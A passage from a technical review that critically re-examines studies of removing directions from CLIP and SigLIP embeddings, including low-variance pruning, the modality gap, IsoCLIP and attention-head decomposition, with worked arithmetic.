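The researchers computed one covariance matrix for text, from a million captions in the web dataset LAION-2B, and one for images, from the 1.2 million ImageNet training images and about 250,000 LAION images. They scaled each matrix so that its eigenvalues sum to 1 and averaged the two:

$$\Sigma_{\text{avg}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Sigma_{\text{img}} + \Sigma_{\text{text}}\right)$$

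The eigenvalues of $\Sigma_{\text{avg}}$, plotted from largest to smallest on a logarithmic scale, decline gradually and then fall sharply. The elbow method places a cutoff at the bend. The researchers applied the lowest of the six models' cutoffs, about $10^{-3.6}$ (0.00025), to every model and projected out all eigenvectors with eigenvalues below it.

They tested the result on zero-shot ImageNet classification and on the cosine similarity between LAION images and their captions. They scored classification by top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five highest-scoring ones. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions "from the original basis", which apparently means stored coordinates, and repeated this 500 times.

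| Model | Removed | Share of variance removed, at most | Top-5 before | Top-5 after | Top-5 after random removal | Change in caption cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 14 of 512 (3%) | 0.4% | 85.2 | 85.2 | 84.9 ± 0.04 | +0.0003 ± 0.0004 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 21 of 512 (4%) | 0.5% | 88.5 | 88.5 | 87.9 ± 0.09 | +0.0009 ± 0.0007 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 164 of 768 (21%) | 4.1% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.3 ± 0.07 | +0.0009 ± 0.0007 |
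| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 118 of 768 (15%) | 3.0% | 92.7 | 92.6 | 91.9 ± 0.05 | +0.0160 ± 0.0031 |
| SigLIP2 ViT-B/16 | 185 of 768 (24%) | 4.6% | 88.0 | 88.0 | 85.2 ± 0.22 | +0.0159 ± 0.0038 |
| SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 | 405 of 1,024 (40%) | 10.2% | 89.0 | 88.4 | 83.9 ± 0.56 | +0.0100 ± 0.0028 |

The third column is the number of removed directions times the cutoff, which gives an upper limit on their share of the averaged variance. The other figures come from the study.

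The study's appendix describes SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 as an exception that can benefit slightly from random removal. That doesn't fit the table, where random removal lowers this model's score by 5.1 points on average, the largest drop among the six models. If ± 0.56 is the standard deviation across draws, the original score of 89.0 is about nine standard deviations above the average draw.

The number of removed dimensions also depends on the use of one fixed cutoff for every model. Because the eigenvalues always sum to 1, their average is 1/512 in the smallest embeddings and 1/1,024 in the largest. The cutoff of 0.00025 is therefore 13% of the average in the smallest embeddings and 26% in the largest, so more directions fall below it in a wider embedding even if the eigenvalues follow the same curve. Width can't be the whole explanation, since three models with the same width of 768 dimensions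 lose between 118 and 185 of them. But the rise from 3% to 40% is not a clean measure of how much noise each model stores. Grzywaczewski and colleagues say that a separate cutoff for each model might work better.

### Why a small effect was likely

Removing a subspace lowers the dot product of an image and a text by the dot product of their removed parts. Write the removed part of the image as $m_x + a$, where $m_x$ is the average over all images and $a$ is this image's deviation from it. Write the removed part of the text as $m_t + b$ in the same way. The reduction is then

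$$(m_x + a)\cdot(m_t + b) = m_x\cdot m_t + a\cdot m_t + m_x\cdot b + a\cdot b$$

The first term is the same for every image and text, and the second depends on the image but is the same for every class, so neither changes which class gets the highest dot product. Only $m_x \cdot b$ and $a \cdot b$ can, and both contain $b$, which is small because the experimenters chose directions with little variance.

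For an image and a text drawn independently, the standard deviation of $a \cdot b$ is at most the cutoff times the square root of the number of directions. For CLIP ViT-L/14 that is $0.00025 \times \sqrt{164} \approx 0.003$, in units where each modality has a total variance of 1. Vectors of length 1 can't have a larger total variance than that, so 0.003 is also roughly an upper limit in cosine similarity. In the earlier example of the red and blue birds, the two captions differed by 0.04, so a change of 0.003 would not alter that decision. It would reverse only decisions between nearly tied classes.

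The term $m_x \cdot b$ can be somewhat larger. Its typical size is 0.005 if all images share a component of 0.3 along one removed direction and texts vary along that direction with a standard deviation of 0.016 (the square root of the cutoff). The term raises the scores of the same classes on every image.

This arithmetic does not depend on what the directions encode. Suppose one of them recorded the shape of a bird's beak perfectly, but with a tiny amplitude in both images and text. Deleting it would remove that record of the beak but hardly change zero-shot accuracy. The result shows that zero-shot classification makes little use of these directions, not that they contain no information. A small change in accuracy on one benchmark can also hide losses elsewhere.

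### The random directions were not a fair match

Deleting 164 random directions from CLIP ViT-L/14 lowers performance by 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 for the 164 directions below the cutoff. This control shows that removing a lot of variance does more damage than removing a little, but it is weak evidence that the low-variance directions are noise. Random directions carry an average share of the variance, so 164 of 768 carry about 21% of it, while the low-variance ones carry at most 4.1%. To match that 4.1%, the control would need to delete only about 32 random directions.

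Two rows of the table allow a rough comparison at equal variance. Removing 21 of CLIP ViT-B/16's 512 dimensions at random takes out 4.1% of the variance and lowers performance by 0.6 points. Removing 164 low-variance directions from CLIP ViT-L/14 takes out at most the same share and lowers performance by 0.1 points. This is some evidence that the low-variance directions matter less than their variance would suggest. The evidence is weak, partly because the models differ and partly because a stored coordinate usually overlaps with the leading eigenvectors. Deleting 21 coordinates therefore removes part of the directions where images and texts vary most, and these contribute disproportionately to the score because it multiplies the image and text deviations. The same total variance spread over 164 weak directions has less effect.

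According to *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024), a few stored coordinates have very large differences between the image average and the text average, and deleting coordinates in order of that difference sharply reduces performance at first. Some random draws will include these coordinates. If one of them caused most of the performance loss, draws that missed it would do much better than draws that included it. The spread across draws is only ± 0.07 for CLIP ViT-L/14, so a single coordinate probably doesn't cause most of the loss.

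### Why cosine similarity rises

Grzywaczewski and colleagues also report that images become more similar to their own captions after the removal. This is not necessarily an improvement, because cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the two vectors, and projection shortens both.

Take an image and a caption of length 1 with a cosine of 0.25. Suppose the removed subspace contains 5% of each vector's squared length, and the removed parts are perpendicular to each other, so they contribute nothing to the dot product. After the projection the dot product is still 0.25, but each vector has length $\sqrt{0.95}$:

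$$\frac{0.25}{\sqrt{0.95}\,\sqrt{0.95}} = \frac{0.25}{0.95} \approx 0.263$$

The gain of 0.013 is about the same size as the gains in the SigLIP models. It would be the same if the removed part of the image vector described details that the caption doesn't mention, such as the lighting, the camera angle and the number of leaves on a tree. The projection would then have raised the cosine by discarding accurate information about the picture.

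More generally, let $s$ be the share of squared length removed from each vector, $c$ the original cosine and $r$ the dot product of the removed parts. The new cosine is $(c - r)/(1 - s)$, which is larger than $c$ whenever $r/s$ is smaller than $c$. Since $r/s$ is the cosine between the removed parts, a higher new cosine means only that an image and its caption were less similar in the removed subspace than in the full embedding.

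The rise seems to depend more on model family than on embedding size, although the researchers describe it as growing with embedding size. All three SigLIP-type models gain at least 0.010, while no CLIP model gains as much as 0.001. Within each family, a larger embedding doesn't bring a larger gain. CLIP ViT-L/14 gains no more than CLIP ViT-B/16 despite having 256 more dimensions, and the larger SigLIP2 model gains less than the smaller one.

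### The difference between the image and text averages

The rise in cosine could also come from the term $m_x \cdot m_t$ in the four-part formula. Because of the modality gap, images and texts have different averages. Each covariance matrix in the experiment describes variation around its own modality's average, so neither captures the difference between the averages. A direction can therefore rank near the bottom of the list even if it separates every image from every text. The projection would remove that separation because it sets the components to zero instead of replacing them with their averages.

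For example, suppose every image has a component near +0.1 along one removed direction, and every text has a component near −0.1. Removing that direction raises every image-text dot product by about 0.01. True and false captions gain the same amount, so the model still picks the same caption. This would produce both SigLIP results, a higher cosine and almost unchanged accuracy. Measuring the similarity of mismatched pairs would reveal this uniform increase, but the study reports only matched pairs.

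Two papers give theoretical reasons to expect part of the difference between image and text embeddings to lie in low-variance directions. Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt*, fed images and captions to a randomly initialised CLIP with 512 dimensions. Twenty-five dimensions accounted for 99% of the variance in the image embeddings, and 230 for 99% of that in the text embeddings. This leaves at least 257 dimensions in which both are close to constant, usually at different values, and contrastive training provides almost no gradient to bring those values together. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, show that training itself can also reduce variance in the direction that separates the two. They prove that when image and text embeddings start out as two tight, well-separated clusters, early training shrinks the variance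 of each cluster along the line between them. They also show that the separation can arise without dimensional collapse, so finding a separation doesn't establish that collapse occurred.

Measurements on a trained CLIP support only part of this. Zhang and colleagues found that the difference between the averages had a length of 0.83 on COCO and was nearly the same in every group of 100 pairs. Its cosine with the differences between individual images averaged 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.06. They take this as evidence that it is perpendicular to those differences. But the average has to be zero, because swapping the two images reverses the sign. A randomly oriented vector in 512 dimensions would give a standard deviation of about 0.044. If the difference between the averages lay entirely below the cutoff of Grzywaczewski and colleagues, the standard deviation could be no more than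 about 0.022, assuming the same data. So in that model at least some of the difference between the averages must lie in directions with more variance. Chowers and colleagues likewise found that in practice this difference is not completely perpendicular to the variation within each modality.

The projection therefore probably removes some of the difference between the averages, but how much is unknown for all six models. A simple way to measure this is to project the difference onto the removed subspace and compare its squared length before and after projection. Grzywaczewski and colleagues leave the link between their noise directions and the modality gap to future work.

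### Overlap between ImageNet classes

To show that the directions are not specific to certain images, the researchers computed a separate covariance matrix for each ImageNet class. From each matrix, they took as many of the lowest-variance directions as they had removed, then compared the two subspaces using the average squared cosine of the angles between them. This score was above 0.5 for most models and above 0.9 for CLIP ViT-L/14 and SigLIP2 ViT-L/16. The low-variance subspaces of two unrelated classes also had a score of 0.91 with each other in CLIP ViT-L/14.

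Chance overlap is not zero, however. A random unit vector in $d$ dimensions has an average squared component of $1/d$ along each direction, so $p/d$ of its squared length falls in any given $p$-dimensional subspace. The expected score for two random $p$-dimensional subspaces is therefore

$$\frac{p}{d} = \frac{164}{768} \approx 0.21$$

for CLIP ViT-L/14, and 0.40 for SigLIP2 ViT-L/16. On a scale where chance is 0 and identity is 1, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.87 for the first model and 0.83 for the second. The two smallest CLIP models have chance levels of only 0.03 and 0.04, so a score of 0.5 would mean a good deal there. The overlap is real.

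This result is also less surprising than it looks, because the total variance along a direction is the average variance within classes plus the variance between the class averages. A direction with little total variance must therefore have little variance within the average class. About 1.2 million of the 1.45 million images used to compute the overall image covariance came from ImageNet, so the ImageNet classes are hardly independent of that covariance.

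There is also a mechanical explanation. CLIP's embedding is the output of a learned matrix, and if that matrix has small singular values, the corresponding output directions will have low variance for almost any set of images. Jing and colleagues describe this link between weights and embeddings in their linear networks. The overlap is decent evidence for the study's claim that the subspace belongs to the model and not to particular classes, but it has no bearing on the claim that the subspace's content is meaningless.

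### Images with large components in the subspace

Finally, Grzywaczewski and colleagues projected image embeddings from CLIP ViT-L/14 onto the removed subspace and looked at the images with the longest projections. When they estimated the directions from LAION alone, most of these images were placeholders that websites display when a picture is unavailable. When they used ImageNet for the image covariance and LAION only for the text, many of the top images came from Marvel films.

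An input with a large component in a low-variance subspace is unusual. Variance is the average squared deviation from the mean, so if many inputs deviated a lot along a direction, its variance would be high. At most one input in 100 can have a squared deviation over 100 times the average.

Betser, Levi and Gilboa (2025) turned this fact into a measure of how typical an input is, in *Whitened CLIP as a Likelihood Surrogate of Images and Captions*. Their method whitens the embeddings, which is also the first step of LEACE: it subtracts the mean and divides the component along each eigenvector $v_j$ by $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$. The squared length of the result is

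$$\|y\|^2 = \sum_j \frac{\left(v_j\cdot(x-\mu)\right)^2}{\lambda_j}$$

A deviation of 0.1 adds 1 to this sum along a direction with variance 0.01, and 100 along a direction with variance 0.0001. If whitened embeddings followed a standard normal distribution, the log-likelihood of an input would be $-\tfrac{1}{2}\|y\|^2$ plus a constant, so inputs with longer whitened vectors would be less probable.

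Betser and colleagues tried this on altered versions of ImageNet, using COCO images to estimate the covariance. Photographs that are difficult for classifiers had slightly longer vectors than ordinary ones. Adding random pixel noise lengthened the vectors further, and heavier noise had a larger effect. Among artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, graffiti was closest to photographs and video-game images were furthest away. A long vector can thus result from meaningless corruption or from a difference in style that any viewer would notice and could describe, and we can't tell which from the length alone.

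The score also depends on the dataset used to estimate the covariance. Betser and colleagues scored the same COCO images twice, once with a covariance from COCO and once with one from Flickr8k, a similar collection of captioned photographs. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.69.

The Marvel images look like a case of the same dependence. The films came out after ImageNet, so directions that distinguish their images from others would have had little variance in that dataset. When the researchers used LAION as the reference data instead, with the same model and pictures, they found no Marvel pictures near the top. Grzywaczewski and colleagues suggest that the films were outside the distribution of the images used for the estimate, and they recommend varied data for this reason. But a still from a superhero film has plenty of content, so if it projects strongly onto a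 "noise" subspace, at least some directions in that subspace encode content that is merely rare in the reference set.

A direction can identify one rare kind of picture without error and still be assigned to the noise subspace. Suppose a direction has the value 1 for that kind of picture, which makes up one input in 5,000, and 0 for all other inputs. Its variance is about 0.0002, below the cutoff of 0.00025, even though a value of 1 is as large as the typical distance of an embedding from the mean.

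The placeholders seem to fit the noise interpretation better, since they depict nothing. But they are weak evidence, because the procedure finds rare images whatever the subspace encodes, and near-identical grey boxes are rare among photographs. A list of the most extreme cases also doesn't show what the same directions do for images with shorter projections.

A later paper, *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026), tests more directly whether low-variance directions contain information. It first corrects the probabilistic interpretation of Whitened CLIP. If whitened embeddings were normally distributed in 768 dimensions, their lengths would have a standard deviation of 0.71. Betser and colleagues measured 3.94 for images and compared it with a theoretical value of 3.96, which they apparently calculated from their own measured mean. Whitening makes those two numbers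 agree for any distribution, so their agreement isn't evidence that the embeddings are normally distributed. In Ahnouch and Elaachak's test, a threshold that should flag the least likely 1% of images flagged 31%. The lengths still rank images sensibly by how unusual they are, but they don't give probabilities.

They then split the whitened embedding into its leading directions and a low-variance part. For images in CLIP ViT-L/14, the 95 leading directions hold 66% of the squared length before whitening and 12% afterwards, so the low-variance part dominates the score. They also tested how well the score distinguishes COCO images from those of five other datasets, using CLIP ViT-B/32 with COCO as the reference. The low-variance part alone reached an AUROC of 0.896, and the full score reached 0.895. The leading directions alone reached 0.414, which is below chance.

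Ahnouch and Elaachak also divided the low-variance directions of CLIP ViT-L/14 into two halves and measured each image's squared length in both. If the components were independent noise of constant strength, the two lengths would be unrelated, and in artificial normal data with matching covariance their correlation was −0.08. In the real embeddings it was +0.76, so an image far from average in one half tends to be far from average in the other. In their model of the data, each low-variance component is random noise multiplied by a scale that depends on the image, and that scale is larger for images with few close neighbours in the embedding space. The combined length of these components could then indicate how unusual an image is, even if the individual components are uninformative.

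If that is right, deleting such directions would do little harm to ImageNet classification but more to a system that has to notice unfamiliar inputs. However, the two analyses use very different cutoffs. Ahnouch and Elaachak count all but 95 of the 768 dimensions as low-variance, while Grzywaczewski and colleagues count only the bottom 164, so the signal could lie mostly in the 509 dimensions that only Ahnouch and Elaachak include.

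## Directions that separate images from text

Low-variance directions are hard to interpret because nobody knows in advance what they encode. The modality gap is the opposite case. Its direction records whether an input is an image or a text, but that information has no obvious use. CLIP's zero-shot classifier only compares images with texts, and the user already knows which is which. The gap is also large, and finding it takes one subtraction:

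$$\Delta = \mu_{\text{img}} - \mu_{\text{txt}}$$

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave the first account of the gap between image and text embeddings in *Mind the Gap*. In CLIP, the average embedding of 5,000 COCO images was 0.82 away from the average embedding of their captions. They also found gaps in models for videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

The gap between image and text embeddings exists before training. Embeddings from an untrained network all point in nearly the same direction, whatever the input. In an untrained ResNet, an image network, the average cosine between two embeddings is 0.99. When Liang and colleagues initialised a network 25 times with different random weights, each version's embeddings occupied a different narrow cone. The two networks of a dual encoder therefore place images and texts in separate cones from the start, and contrastive training keeps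 them apart. On this account, the gap is left over from initialisation, so we might expect deleting it to do no harm.

### Deleting the coordinates that differ most

*Two Effects, One Trigger* reports a removal test on the stored coordinates of embeddings. The researchers used CLIP ViT-B/16 and SigLIP ViT-B/16 for their detailed analyses. For each coordinate, they computed the absolute difference between its average over images and its average over texts. They set the coordinate with the largest difference to zero in every embedding, rescaled the embeddings to length 1, and measured performance. They repeated this with the coordinate with the next-largest difference, and so on.

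On COCO, with 5,000 images and 25,000 captions, they measured how often the top-ranked caption belonged to the image. On ImageNet, they measured top-1 accuracy on 50,000 photographs.

Two of the coordinates with the largest differences were enough to separate images from text perfectly. Deleting coordinates in descending order of difference gradually closed the gap between images and text. Performance partly recovered on both datasets after its sharp initial fall.

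Each step only deletes coordinates, so embeddings with 50 missing can't contain more information than the same embeddings with five missing. If the model answers more questions correctly after 50 deletions than after five, the information for those extra answers was still there after five, but the cosine comparison failed to use it. The recovered part of the drop was therefore not a loss of information. The rest could be due to lost information or to information the comparison failed to use.

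According to the researchers, this happens because these coordinates are so large that deleting them and rescaling changes which captions are nearest to which images. They illustrate it with an invented image embedding $(8,\ 0.6,\ 0.7,\ 0.3)$, a correct caption $(5,\ 0.13,\ 0.035,\ 0.02)$ and a wrong one $(5,\ 1.5,\ 0.7,\ 0.45)$. Deleting the first coordinate brings the wrong caption closer to the image than the correct one, and deleting the second as well reverses this. The last two columns below show the results when the same vectors are scaled to length 1 at the start but not rescaled after the deletions.

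| Coordinates deleted | Correct caption, rescaled | Wrong caption, rescaled | Correct caption, not rescaled | Wrong caption, not rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.995 | 0.975 | 0.995 | 0.975 |
| First | 0.822 | 0.917 | 0.003 | 0.036 |
| First and second | 0.993 | 0.986 | 0.001 | 0.015 |

The recovery in this example comes entirely from rescaling, but the first error does not, since the wrong caption wins with or without it. It is easy to test whether the same is true of CLIP's real curve by repeating the deletions without rescaling.

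Another finding in the paper suggests a second explanation. The coordinates that separate the modalities vary a lot within one modality and hardly at all within the other. Suppose every image has a component of about 0.6 along one coordinate, while captions vary along it with a standard deviation of 0.03. The coordinate then raises or lowers a caption's score by about $0.6 \times 0.03 = 0.018$, and by the same amount for every image. This offset is the term $m_x \cdot b$ from the analysis of low-variance pruning, but with a much larger $b$. Training adjusted the other coordinates to work with these offsets, so deleting the coordinate could produce many wrong matches even though it contained nothing about any particular picture. An experimenter could check this by replacing the coordinate in every image with its average across images and leaving the captions unchanged, which preserves the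 offset. If performance did not change, the offset was all that the coordinate contributed to the task.

### Moving the gap without changing the matches

The coordinates in that experiment contain the gap, but they also contain differences between captions. Chowers and colleagues separate the two. Take an image $y$, two captions $t_j$ and $t_k$, and move all captions by the same vector $\alpha v$. The difference between the two squared distances becomes

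$$\|y - t_j\|^2 - \|y - t_k\|^2 + 2\alpha\, v\cdot(t_j - t_k)$$

If $v$ is perpendicular to every difference between captions, the last term is zero and the nearest caption stays the same for every image. Closing the gap along $v$ then doesn't change any classification, provided the captions are not rescaled afterwards.

The actual gap vector is not quite perpendicular to the differences between captions, so Chowers and colleagues first subtract its components along the covariance eigenvectors of the text embeddings. With a thousand ImageNet class names in 512 dimensions, those eigenvectors would normally span the whole space, and subtracting every component would leave no vector to move the captions along. A second version of the method therefore subtracts only the components along eigenvectors whose variance exceeds a threshold. It moves the captions only in directions where the text embeddings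 vary little, and it slightly reduces accuracy.

The formula also accounts for some mixed results with the full gap vector. Chowers and colleagues found that some models do slightly better on ImageNet with a larger gap, while others do best on COCO retrieval with the gap unchanged. Liang and colleagues reported that widening the gap can improve CLIP's zero-shot classification and its fairness. When $v$ is not perpendicular, the extra term $2\alpha\, v\cdot(t_j - t_k)$ doesn't depend on the image, so moving the captions gives each one a fixed advantage or disadvantage. This may help on one set of captions and hurt on another. Liang and colleagues also rescaled after the shift, which has a separate effect.

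Shifting embeddings can make text and images look much better aligned without improving accuracy. *Two Effects, One Trigger* tested this on MIT-States, a set of photographs labelled with 245 objects and 115 adjectives. For each concept, the researchers averaged the text embeddings of all phrases containing it and did the same for the images. In CLIP ViT-B/16, replacing the average text component with the average image component raised the cosine between a concept's text and image averages from 0.388 to 0.858. Accuracy went from 19.74% to 19.70% on adjectives and from 46.87% to 46.84% on objects.

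The gap does affect robustness to random noise in the caption embeddings, such as the error from rounding them to save storage. An image keeps its classification if the noise is too small to reverse the difference between its two best scores. If every coordinate of both captions has independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in that difference has standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma\|y\|$, where $\|y\|$ is the distance of the image from the average caption. This ignores changes in the captions' lengths. Closing the gap shortens this distance but leaves the difference between the scores unchanged, so noise is less likely to change the classification.

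For example, suppose an image is 0.8 away from the captions along the gap and 0.6 away in perpendicular directions, for a total distance of 1. Suppose also that the best two captions differ by 0.04 and that $\sigma$ is 0.02. The noise in the difference is then 0.028, which reverses the decision about 8% of the time. Closing the gap reduces the distance to 0.6 and the noise to 0.017, so the decision is reversed about 1% of the time.

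Chowers and colleagues found that robustness rose as they closed the gap between images and text and fell as they widened it. This held in several models, both in zero-shot classification and in multiple-choice questions about images. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but this isn't extra evidence, because the algebra guarantees it for a perpendicular shift. Accuracy also rose when they replaced the correct answers with alternative wordings and the wrong ones with other wrong answers. Their theorem doesn't explain this result, since rewording mostly moves captions in directions that the shift doesn't change.

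### Comparing images with images

People also use CLIP to compare images with each other, for instance to find photographs of the same bird species. *IsoCLIP* (Magistri, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) improves such searches by deleting directions that help compare images with text. The method finds these directions in the model's weights, without any data.

Let $f$ be an image's feature vector before CLIP's final matrix $W_i$ maps it into the shared space, and let $g$ and $W_t$ be the equivalents for text. Before division by the lengths, the similarity of an image and a text is

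$$(W_i f)\cdot(W_t g) = f^\top (W_i^\top W_t)\, g$$

so every comparison between the modalities goes through the single matrix $\Psi = W_i^\top W_t$. A comparison of two images uses $W_i^\top W_i$ instead. When Magistri and colleagues worked out how training adjusts an image's features, they found that $\Psi$ pulls the image towards its caption and pushes it away from other captions. $W_i^\top W_i$ appears only in a term that accounts for the vector's length. No part of the training objective compares two different images.

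The method has three steps:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition $\Psi = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $U$ are directions in the image features, and those of $V$ are the matching directions in the text features.
2. Plot the singular values from largest to smallest. In the CLIP models examined, they fall steeply at the start, stay fairly level across a broad middle band, and fall steeply again at the end.
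3. Delete the first $k_t$ and the last $k_b$ directions. For images, this means replacing $W_i$ with $W_i U_S U_S^\top$, where $U_S$ contains only the middle columns of $U$. For texts, do the same with $W_t$ and $V$.

The researchers chose $k_t$ and $k_b$ for each model on one image dataset and one caption dataset, then used the same values on all the other datasets. They scored retrieval by mean average precision, which is 100 if every relevant item ranks above every irrelevant one. The image scores below are averages over 13 datasets, and the text scores are averages over three datasets where the task is to find other captions of the same picture.

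| Model | Dimensions | Deleted for images (top + bottom) | Image-to-image score | Deleted for text (top + bottom) | Text-to-text score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 512 | 150 + 50 | 40.9 → 45.1 | 20 + 100 | 37.7 → 41.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 512 | 200 + 50 | 46.3 → 52.8 | 10 + 50 | 37.3 → 41.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 768 | 250 + 200 | 54.3 → 60.7 | 10 + 300 | 38.2 → 43.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 512 | 100 + 100 | 56.3 → 58.6 | 2 + 150 | 42.3 → 45.3 |

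Deleting more than half of the directions in CLIP ViT-L/14 improved its image retrieval by 6.4 points. Average image retrieval also improved in the four other models tested, including SigLIP2, whose nonlinear final layer the researchers had to approximate with a matrix.

Image retrieval benefits from removing many of the top directions, while text retrieval benefits from removing only a few of those and usually more of the bottom ones. When Magistri and colleagues kept only 50 directions of CLIP ViT-B/16 at a time, the top 50 worked worse for image retrieval than for text retrieval, and the bottom 50 worked worse for text retrieval. They suggest that the top directions mostly describe variation specific to text, and the bottom ones variation specific to images. The middle 50 worked far better than either on both tasks.

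Part of the gain comes from weighting the directions more equally, regardless of what the deleted ones contain. Each direction of $W_i$ counts in proportion to the square of its singular value, so one that is three times as strong counts nine times as much, and a few strong directions can dominate the similarity of two images. Setting all the singular values of $W_i$ to 1, which deletes nothing, raised the score of CLIP ViT-B/16 from 46.3 to 49.0, or 2.7 of the 6.5 points gained. The remaining 3.8 points are better evidence that the deleted directions themselves lower the score. But the top directions alone made all images look very similar, as they would if they contained a large component that all images share. Subtracting the average image representation would remove such a component without deleting any direction, but Magistri and colleagues did not include that comparison.

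Text-to-image retrieval got worse with the new matrices. The researchers recommend keeping the original ones for comparing images with text and using the edited ones only within a modality. A direction can therefore help one readout and hinder another in the same model. The earlier coordinate, on which every image has a value of about 0.6, shows how this could happen. When images are compared with captions, it supplies offsets that the rest of the embedding depends on. When two images are compared, it makes up 36% of each vector's squared length but doesn't help distinguish the images, because it adds about 0.36 to every score.

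Deleting bands, as IsoCLIP does, is not the same as removing the modality gap. The gap is a difference between averages, while $\Psi$ describes how strongly directions in one modality connect to directions in the other. How much of the gap lies in the deleted bands is unknown.

### Features that respond to one modality

Papadimitriou and colleagues made a similar comparison for single features of their sparse autoencoders. They divided each feature's average activation on images by the sum of its average activations on images and on texts. A score near 1 means the feature responds almost only to images, and a score near 0 means almost only to text. In all four models, almost every feature scored close to 0 or 1.

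Many of these features point in directions almost perpendicular to the subspace that encodes modality, so modality is not mainly what they encode. Suppose $r$ is a direction for redness and $v$ is the direction of the gap between images and text, perpendicular to $r$. The autoencoder might learn one feature along $0.98r + 0.2v$ and another along $0.98r - 0.2v$. Their cosine is 0.92, so they represent almost the same concept. But images have a large positive component along $v$ and texts a large negative one, so an autoencoder limited to a few features per input will activate the first for red images and the second for captions that mention red.

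Papadimitriou and colleagues look for such pairs with a "bridge score", which multiplies how strongly two features are active together, one in an image and the other in its caption, by the cosine between their directions. A pair with a high score helps match images with captions, even though each feature responds only to images or only to text.

Deleting the first feature's direction as "image-specific" would remove 96% of the squared length of $r$, and with it most of the colour information in both images and captions. Deleting $v$ would leave both features nearly intact and pointing the same way. How selectively a feature responds is therefore a poor guide to what information would be lost by removing its direction.

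### Noise, bias or function

The case for calling the gap noise rests on its origin in random weights and on the results of Chowers and colleagues, who could close its perpendicular part with no loss of accuracy and a gain in robustness. But noise varies unpredictably from one input to the next, whereas an image's component along that part of the gap is nearly the same as every other image's. "Bias" fits better, in the sense of a constant offset. (In work on removing textual bias from generative VLMs, the word means something else, namely favouring language over the picture.)

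Comparisons between models don't show whether this offset is harmful. Across 98 dual encoders, *Two Effects, One Trigger* found that a larger offset goes with slightly better performance, probably because larger models have both. Among models with the same training data, the correlation was negative in seven of ten comparisons, but only two of those seven were statistically significant, as was one of the three positive ones.

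The evidence for a function concerns confidence. Suppose every embedding has a share $s$ of its squared length along the gap, with opposite signs for images and texts, and let $c$ be the cosine between the remaining parts. The score is then

$$-s + (1-s)\,c$$

The first term is the same for all captions, but the factor $1-s$ shrinks the differences between them. A distance of 0.82 between the averages corresponds to $s \approx 0.17$. If CLIP's scaled scores for two captions differ by 4, deleting the gap and rescaling would widen the difference to 4.8 and raise the higher-scoring caption's probability from 98.2% to 99.2%. The prediction would stay the same, so a removal test that counts correct answers can't detect this change.

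*Two Effects, One Trigger* gives some evidence that training uses the gap in this way. The researchers trained a CLIP model on about 9.3 million images with full captions, then continued training with only a random quarter of each caption, which makes the right match more uncertain. CLIP can express more uncertainty by lowering the learned factor that multiplies its scores. When the researchers froze this factor, the gap grew much more than when the factor was free to change, but the model's uncertainty ended up about the same in both cases. They note that the factor applies to all inputs equally, while embeddings can adjust for each one. They do not claim that the larger gap causes the higher uncertainty.

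*Two Effects, One Trigger* also argues that the gap comes from captions leaving out much of what images show, not from initialisation. One test trained a dual encoder on pairs of images, with both networks starting from the same weights, so there was no gap at first. After training on identical pairs, the two networks' average embeddings were 0.058 apart. When the second image of a pair was a random crop half of the time, the distance was 0.265. Chowers and colleagues object that if two images share one caption, the best solution places all three at the same point, without a gap. However, their example has no other caption to push anything away, and *Two Effects, One Trigger* had added extra pairs to its own example to avoid this case. But simulations by Chowers and colleagues also produce a gap from perfectly matched pairs that start in separate clusters, so either cause seems to be enough.

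The perpendicular part of the gap is thus best called a bias. It does not affect which caption the model chooses, though it may help set the model's confidence. The coordinates with the largest gap, by contrast, also contain differences between inputs, and CLIP relies on them to match images with text. The directions that IsoCLIP deletes also help CLIP compare images with text, but they hinder it when it compares images with each other.

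## Removing attention heads and singular vectors inside CLIP

IsoCLIP edits the last matrix before the shared space, and most other removals from CLIP described so far change the finished embedding. That embedding is a sum of terms, each from a known part of the network. Removing individual terms can therefore test claims about where inside CLIP a property, such as the background of a photograph, enters the embedding.

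### The embedding as a sum

In the transformer versions of CLIP's image encoder, the class token has a running total. Every layer adds to it twice, first the outputs of its attention heads and then the output of an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Let $z$ be the token's starting vector, $a_{l,h}$ the contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$, $m_l$ that of the layer's MLP, and $W$ the final matrix. Before scaling to length 1, the embedding is

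$$x = Wz + \sum_{l,h} W a_{l,h} + \sum_l W m_l$$

(A normalisation step precedes $W$, but for any one image it is a fixed rescaling and shift.) Every term lies in the shared space, so we can take its dot product with any caption's embedding. An image's score for "a photo of a red bird" is therefore a sum of scores from individual heads and MLPs.

In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) used this sum to find which terms matter. They worked mainly with the ViT-L/14 model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. Replacing all the MLP terms with their averages over ImageNet lowered zero-shot accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Replacing the attention terms in the same way in every layer except the last four also made little difference, but accuracy fell drastically when they also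 replaced those four.

However, CLIP may still need its MLPs and its first 20 layers, because the experiment replaced only their direct contributions to the embedding. Later heads still received the original outputs of the earlier layers, and anything they computed from those outputs stayed in the embedding. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, by the same researchers, examines these indirect effects for single neurons.

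### Labelling heads with text

To find out what each of the 64 late heads contributes, Gandelsman and colleagues developed TextSpan:

1. Run the model on many images and collect the head's contribution to each embedding.
2. Embed 3,498 short descriptions written by ChatGPT, such as "Image with a red color", and project them onto the subspace that the head's contributions span.
3. Compute the dot product of every description with every contribution, and select the description whose dot products vary most from image to image.
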